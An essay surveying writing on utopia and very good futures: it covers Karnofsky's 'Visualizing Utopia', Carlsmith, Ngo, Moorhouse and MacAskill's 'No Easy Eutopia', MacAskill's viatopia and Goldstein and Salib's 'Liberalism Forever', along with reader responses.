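Joe Carlsmith suspected that futures built from familiar pleasures are too limited. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of apes who wonder whether to evolve into humans and list plenty of bananas as an advantage. In the third of Karnofsky's worlds, people play virtual basketball with professional skills, which may be the same kind of mistake.

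Carlsmith started from the best moments of people's lives, when joy, love or beauty makes them feel more awake than usual, and asked what even better experiences would be like. Such moments show that life can be at least that good, and he thought it could be far better, because the human brain uses only about 20 watts and its signals travel at most some hundreds of metres per second, both far below what physics allows. A reader who can't imagine constant bliss can still remember one very good evening and try to imagine something better.

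But the extrapolation could fail. Carlsmith accepted that a future beyond our understanding can lose all its content and appeal, and that humans might not value anything much deeper or more intense than what they have now. If Orwell was right that people recognise happiness by contrast, the best moments may also get part of their value from the contrast with ordinary days.

Richard Ngo's *Characterising utopia* (2020), which he offered in the comments on *Visualizing Utopia*, is mostly a long list of ways life could improve. Ngo, an AI researcher, observed that people who hope to transform humanity through technology usually focus on individual traits such as happiness, longevity and intelligence, whereas most people find meaning in their relationships. He therefore listed improvements to relationships and to humanity as a whole alongside improvements to individual lives, including an end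 to loneliness, friendships that last far longer than today's lifetimes, and a much larger say in local decisions. He did not join them into a single story, because he thought grand narratives were seductive but more likely to miss the point.

Karnofsky's survey found that people like single features of a utopia more than whole worlds, so a list suits his findings. But a list can hide conflicts between the features. Ngo dealt with some of these by putting changes in a separate group when he did not know which direction was best, including changes to privacy, constant pleasure and the merging of minds. He was also torn between unity and freedom, because he liked the idea of letting people live in radically different ways but thought their disagreements would make the rest of his list harder to achieve.

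Ngo and Karnofsky treated status differently. Jealousy and disappointed ambition help keep Karnofsky's third world from being dull, and people in the fourth mind them less because they have become calmer. Ngo wanted to change the competition itself, since not everyone can reach the top. He would turn aggressive instincts towards recreational sport, encourage people to measure themselves within smaller communities, and make sure that nobody stayed at the bottom of every hierarchy. Ruth might still fail as a critic, but she could expect to be admired for something else.

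## From "hard to describe" to "still possible"

Karnofsky conceded that people may never agree on one utopia, since some want to abolish economic inequality and others want to keep it. Even a world where everyone picks their own mini-world might not suit everybody. He still concluded that a very good future is possible, by an argument with roughly five steps:

1. Attempts to describe a utopia put most people off.
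2. They do so because detailed descriptions sound dull, homogeneous and alien, while abstract ones leave readers with little to picture.
3. People's dislike of utopias is therefore weak evidence against a very good future.
4. Gradual change, through many separate choices, has made the world better so far.
5. A future that people would find satisfying is therefore possible, and losing it would be "a special kind of tragedy".

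Karnofsky hoped people would improve the world slowly and drop the experiments that went badly. He did not expect anyone to design a utopia and then build it. For example, it might become fairly easy to reach the deep calm of his fourth world. Many people would do so, others would complain that this was making life less interesting, and some would then decide to stay as they were.

He thought the last 300 years had gone this way. Much of modern life would horrify someone from the start of that period, but someone who lived through the changes one at a time might feel all right about them. He gave sex as a more recent example. Many people now treat it about as casually as the characters in *Brave New World* do, yet people who want to be monogamous seldom face pressure to stop, and he judged the changes more positive than negative overall. He inferred that many changes sound bad when we imagine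 everyone making them at once, but turn out better when people choose separately. He even thought people were right to resist a very different world if they had not reached it step by step.

### Testing the inference

Explaining away an objection removes a reason for doubt without adding a reason for belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a satisfying future is possible. They think people are 95% likely to dislike descriptions of utopia if no such future is possible, and 80% likely if one is. When they learn that people do dislike them, their estimate should fall to about 46%. If Karnofsky then persuades them that people would be equally likely to dislike the descriptions either way, their estimate should return to 50%, but no higher.

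The positive case therefore depends on the record of gradual change, and Karnofsky doubted that this record goes back very far. In the title of another Cold Takes post, he asks whether life got better in the pre-industrial era and answers "Ehhhh". People also made separate choices for thousands of years before 1700, so something else, such as science and industry, probably explains much of the improvement since then.

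Even the recent improvement is open to dispute. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill point out in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year. They think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Someone who lived through the last 300 years and felt all right about them might never have thought about the animals.

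People's acceptance is also weak evidence because people adapt. If a government read slightly more of its citizens' private messages every decade, each generation would compare its privacy with what it had in childhood and find the loss small. After a century nobody would have any privacy and few people would mind, so a witness to the whole process might feel all right about that too. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre lives. Karnofsky could reply that some gains, such as the fall in child mortality, don't depend on how anyone feels about them. But those gains mostly support his conservative utopia, which removes plain evils, and are weaker evidence about worlds that replace most of present life.

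Sexual norms are also an unusually easy case. A couple can stay monogamous whatever their neighbours do, but someone who doesn't want a car has less choice once the shops move out of town and the buses stop. People did not choose many of the other changes they went through in the last 300 years. A reader of another of Karnofsky's posts summarised a claim from the book *The Dawn of Everything* that European powers had to spread their civilisation at gunpoint because it did not spread by itself.

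Gradual choice also requires time and the ability to reverse mistakes. Karnofsky had argued in his "most important century" series that AI could bring very rapid change and that lock-in might follow. Moorhouse and MacAskill think settlement of other star systems could begin within years or decades if AI drives explosive industrial growth.

Attitudes to sex took decades to change, and people could see how others fared before deciding for themselves. Customs need not change as fast as industry, but if AI transformed work and family life within a few years, people would have to decide before they knew the results. Digital people might learn some of the results sooner by having fast-running copies of themselves try a new way of life first, but this wouldn't help if the first decision was irreversible.

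### Why Karnofsky cared

Karnofsky thought utopia mattered even though he had no specific vision to offer. He wanted people to value the long-run future as well as yearly progress against poverty. If humanity could have a glorious future, a catastrophe that ended it would do far more harm than its immediate victims suffered. He feared that people who found every description of that future unappealing would dismiss it and turn to nearer or smaller goals. In the earlier post, he had warned that thinking seriously only about how badly things could go would skew people's decisions.

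His other reason concerns whether knowledge and power are worth having. Some people believe that humanity could not improve the world even with all the power it wanted, because each solution creates an equal problem. If we made ourselves happier, for instance, we might lose the conflict and complexity that give life meaning. Others accept that escaping poverty was good but think further wealth won't help. Karnofsky called this a tempting view when the famous dystopias are masterpieces and the utopias are "creepy slogs". He thought it reflected the limits of imagination more than the facts about utopia.

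The possibility of a good future supports the first reason better than the second. Even a modest chance of something very valuable can justify a lot of effort to protect it, although a civilisation that survives could also turn out terribly. More knowledge and power are worth having only if people are likely enough to use them well, and Karnofsky acknowledged that they have a downside. His confidence went beyond his argument. He said he felt convinced "at a gut level" that people could eventually build a utopia, and called this a "faith in the unseen" that he believed was rational.

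### "No Easy Eutopia"

Karnofsky asked whether people would find a future satisfying. Moorhouse and MacAskill argued that a satisfying future could still miss most of the achievable value.

They measure this on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. A "eutopia", from the Greek for "good", has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50%. They define the values in between using gambles, so a future is worth 0.3 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

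Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. In its wealth, happiness and liberty, this is close to the freedom utopia that won Karnofsky's survey. Many people would call it at least mostly great, but Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several errors that its citizens might never notice.

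One is about population. If value adds up across lives, a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times better than a society confined to one solar system. On that view, the best use of resources might be to support a vast number of people who are each somewhat less happy. But some philosophers hold that a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds a positive threshold. A vast population of happy but very short-lived digital beings could then be worse than none.

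An error could also harm digital beings. If they were owned like software, they might live much worse lives than they could have had, even without suffering. If they were given full rights, they could multiply until they outvoted everyone else, and most of what was worthwhile might disappear if human values matter in some special way. Karnofsky gave digital people full legal rights in his most optimistic story, but he did not discuss what would happen to elections once voters could copy themselves.

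The disagreement about wellbeing also matches two of the doors in Karnofsky's waiting room. If only conscious experience counts, the people behind the door to art, games and science are wasting resources that could have supported constant bliss. If friendship, knowledge and achievement also count, the people in bliss are missing almost everything of value. Today this dispute makes little practical difference, because money, health and education help people on either view. But an advanced civilisation could create beings who had one kind of good without the other. Karnofsky's fifth world lets people choose, but their choices would not settle which view was right.

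The last error concerns how space is used and divided. The first settlers might seize nearly all the resources humanity could ever reach, and if they kept them, a handful of people could control most of the future. Dividing the resources equally could leave much of them with people who had no use for them or used them to do harm. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the universe untouched, while people who value having more flourishing lives would see an empty planet as a loss.

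Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of its good features rather than their sum, in which case any one of many errors could destroy most of that value. They give an example with six features scored from 0 to 1, at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because of the one bad score. On this view, a society that removed evils one at a time, as in Karnofsky's conservative utopia, could fix five problems and still have a poor future because of a sixth that nobody had recognised.

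The model treats the features as independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital beings well might also share out space sensibly, which would make very good futures more common than the arithmetic implies. The view's authors also acknowledge an awkward consequence, which is that they would have to rate a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction above a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that this does not make it right to take such a gamble. They also do not conclude that eutopia is unlikely, because people could aim for it and succeed, as engineers did with flight even though few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane.

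Karnofsky's conclusion holds despite this challenge if all he needs is a future that people find satisfying. But he stressed preventing catastrophes, and the challenge changes that priority. MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but a surviving humanity achieves only 10% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill admits that people know less about how to improve surviving futures than about how to ensure survival, so he gives the two kinds of work roughly equal priority.

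### Viatopia

It is hard to aim for a near-best future without knowing what it would be like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming first for a society that can find its way there, which he calls a viatopia, from the Latin for "by way of". He compares this approach to educating a teenager who has no career in mind, and to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction.

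MacAskill rejected blueprints because each generation's perfect society has looked wrong to later generations. He also rejected the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problems one by one, which the futurist Kevin Kelly called "protopianism" and Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". Karnofsky's gradual improvement is similar to this approach. MacAskill thought it would fail during a transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at everything) because many huge problems would arrive at once. People would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

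His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many futures open, help people reflect on their values, and make decisions in ways that let better arguments win. A step-by-step reformer would want most of these things too, so the two approaches differ mainly in which goals they put first when goals conflict, and the list alone does not settle that order.

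In footnotes to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, Forethought's newsletter edition, MacAskill suggested that Nozick's framework and Scott Alexander's Archipelago could both be viatopias. If people can leave bad societies for better ones, the best should win out over time. Karnofsky's waiting room resembles both, but he presented it as a satisfying place to end up. MacAskill would treat it as a way to find out where to go, and it would do that poorly if most residents forgot what they had learned behind the other doors.

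One commenter objected that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go, so expecting them to reach a useful consensus is itself utopian. Another wondered whether a society should remain a viatopia forever, in case the excellent future it chose turned out to be a narrow one. Karnofsky's picture of people who keep experimenting and changing their minds fits this suggestion better than it fits the idea of a final destination.

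### *Liberalism Forever*

In August 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued in *Liberalism Forever* for relying on existing institutions, namely market economies under democratic government, which they call liberalism. They leave open what the best future would contain and ask which institutions are most likely to lead towards better futures. To answer this, they check whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold in a future with advanced AI and space settlements.

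Goldstein and Salib's argument about correcting mistakes is the most relevant to Karnofsky. Voters can correct a mistake without knowing which policy is best, because they only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib expect this to become more valuable as the future becomes more uncertain and bad policies become easier to entrench. Karnofsky relied on people's ability to back out of changes that disappoint them, and regular elections are one way to preserve that ability.

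They also doubt that lock-in is mainly a technical matter. A leading argument for lock-in assumes one institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers are meant to prevent such an institution from emerging. This is reassuring only if democracies develop the most powerful AI and keep those safeguards while doing so.

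Goldstein and Salib worry that viatopia sounds liberal but might not be in practice. MacAskill defines it as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group of well-meaning people who could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. A liberal society would certainly reach 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it offers the only chance of meeting MacAskill's definition. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which option his view favours. MacAskill could choose the liberal society because its expected value is higher, and he and Moorhouse had already written that there is nothing magical about a 50% threshold.

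The "long reflection" is a larger problem. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed it as a stable period in which people debate what a flourishing society would be before they do anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing by 3% a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. To finish its debate before such a change, a society would have to stop growing, perhaps by banning space settlement or AI development.

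Their own proposal also needs new rules. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy elections. They suggest limiting AI systems' total share of the vote, restricting their reproduction, or denying votes to systems built to serve particular people. They also argue for markets on the assumption that people are better off when they get what they want. They concede that lock-in would be more worrying if this is wrong and wellbeing depends on something else, such as pleasure or friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill were concerned about this kind of error.

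None of these works is a reply to *Visualizing Utopia*. "No Easy Eutopia" and the viatopia essay do not cite Karnofsky. Goldstein and Salib cite Cold Takes twice, on growth and on lock-in, where they object that he left out institutions. They do not mention his posts on utopia.

### How readers responded

*Visualizing Utopia* drew only two comments in Karnofsky's comment thread on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. His earlier post on why utopias sound bad drew twelve, *Utopia links* drew five, and a post questioning the reputation of the Beach Boys album *Pet Sounds* drew about fifteen. Many of the comments on utopia recommended books or favourite fictional worlds.

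*Visualizing Utopia* received two comments. In one, Ngo linked to his own list of improvements. In the other, the reader who quoted Huemer on reincarnation argued that progress may already be making life less meaningful, and gave the example of teenagers who suffer less from other diseases but more from depression. This objection bears on Karnofsky's claim that more knowledge and power are worth having, but the example does not show that either better health or a loss of meaning caused the depression. Karnofsky answered many other comments in the thread but neither of these.

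Andy Matuschak called Karnofsky's posts "a great series", and Rory Gillis used the survey to defend research into ideal AI governance. Carla Cremer, a critic of the effective altruism movement, cited Cold Takes as an example of an "often-incomprehensible fantasy about the future". She was criticising the blog's wider picture of the future. Readers who discussed her remark connected it with Karnofsky's prediction of a galaxy-wide civilisation, which he himself had called wild, and some thought her description uncharitable.

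The utopia posts were still in use in 2026, when a commenter on LessWrong drew on them to advise a writer. The writer, who had raised the Omelas story there that year, was planning a sequel to an interactive work and wanted it to portray a genuine utopia, but feared it would fail as thousands of earlier attempts had. The commenter summarised Karnofsky's diagnosis and his range of worlds, and told the writer to go ahead. The commenter argued that no concrete utopia appeals to everyone, so the writer shouldn't be deterred because many readers would probably dislike this one.
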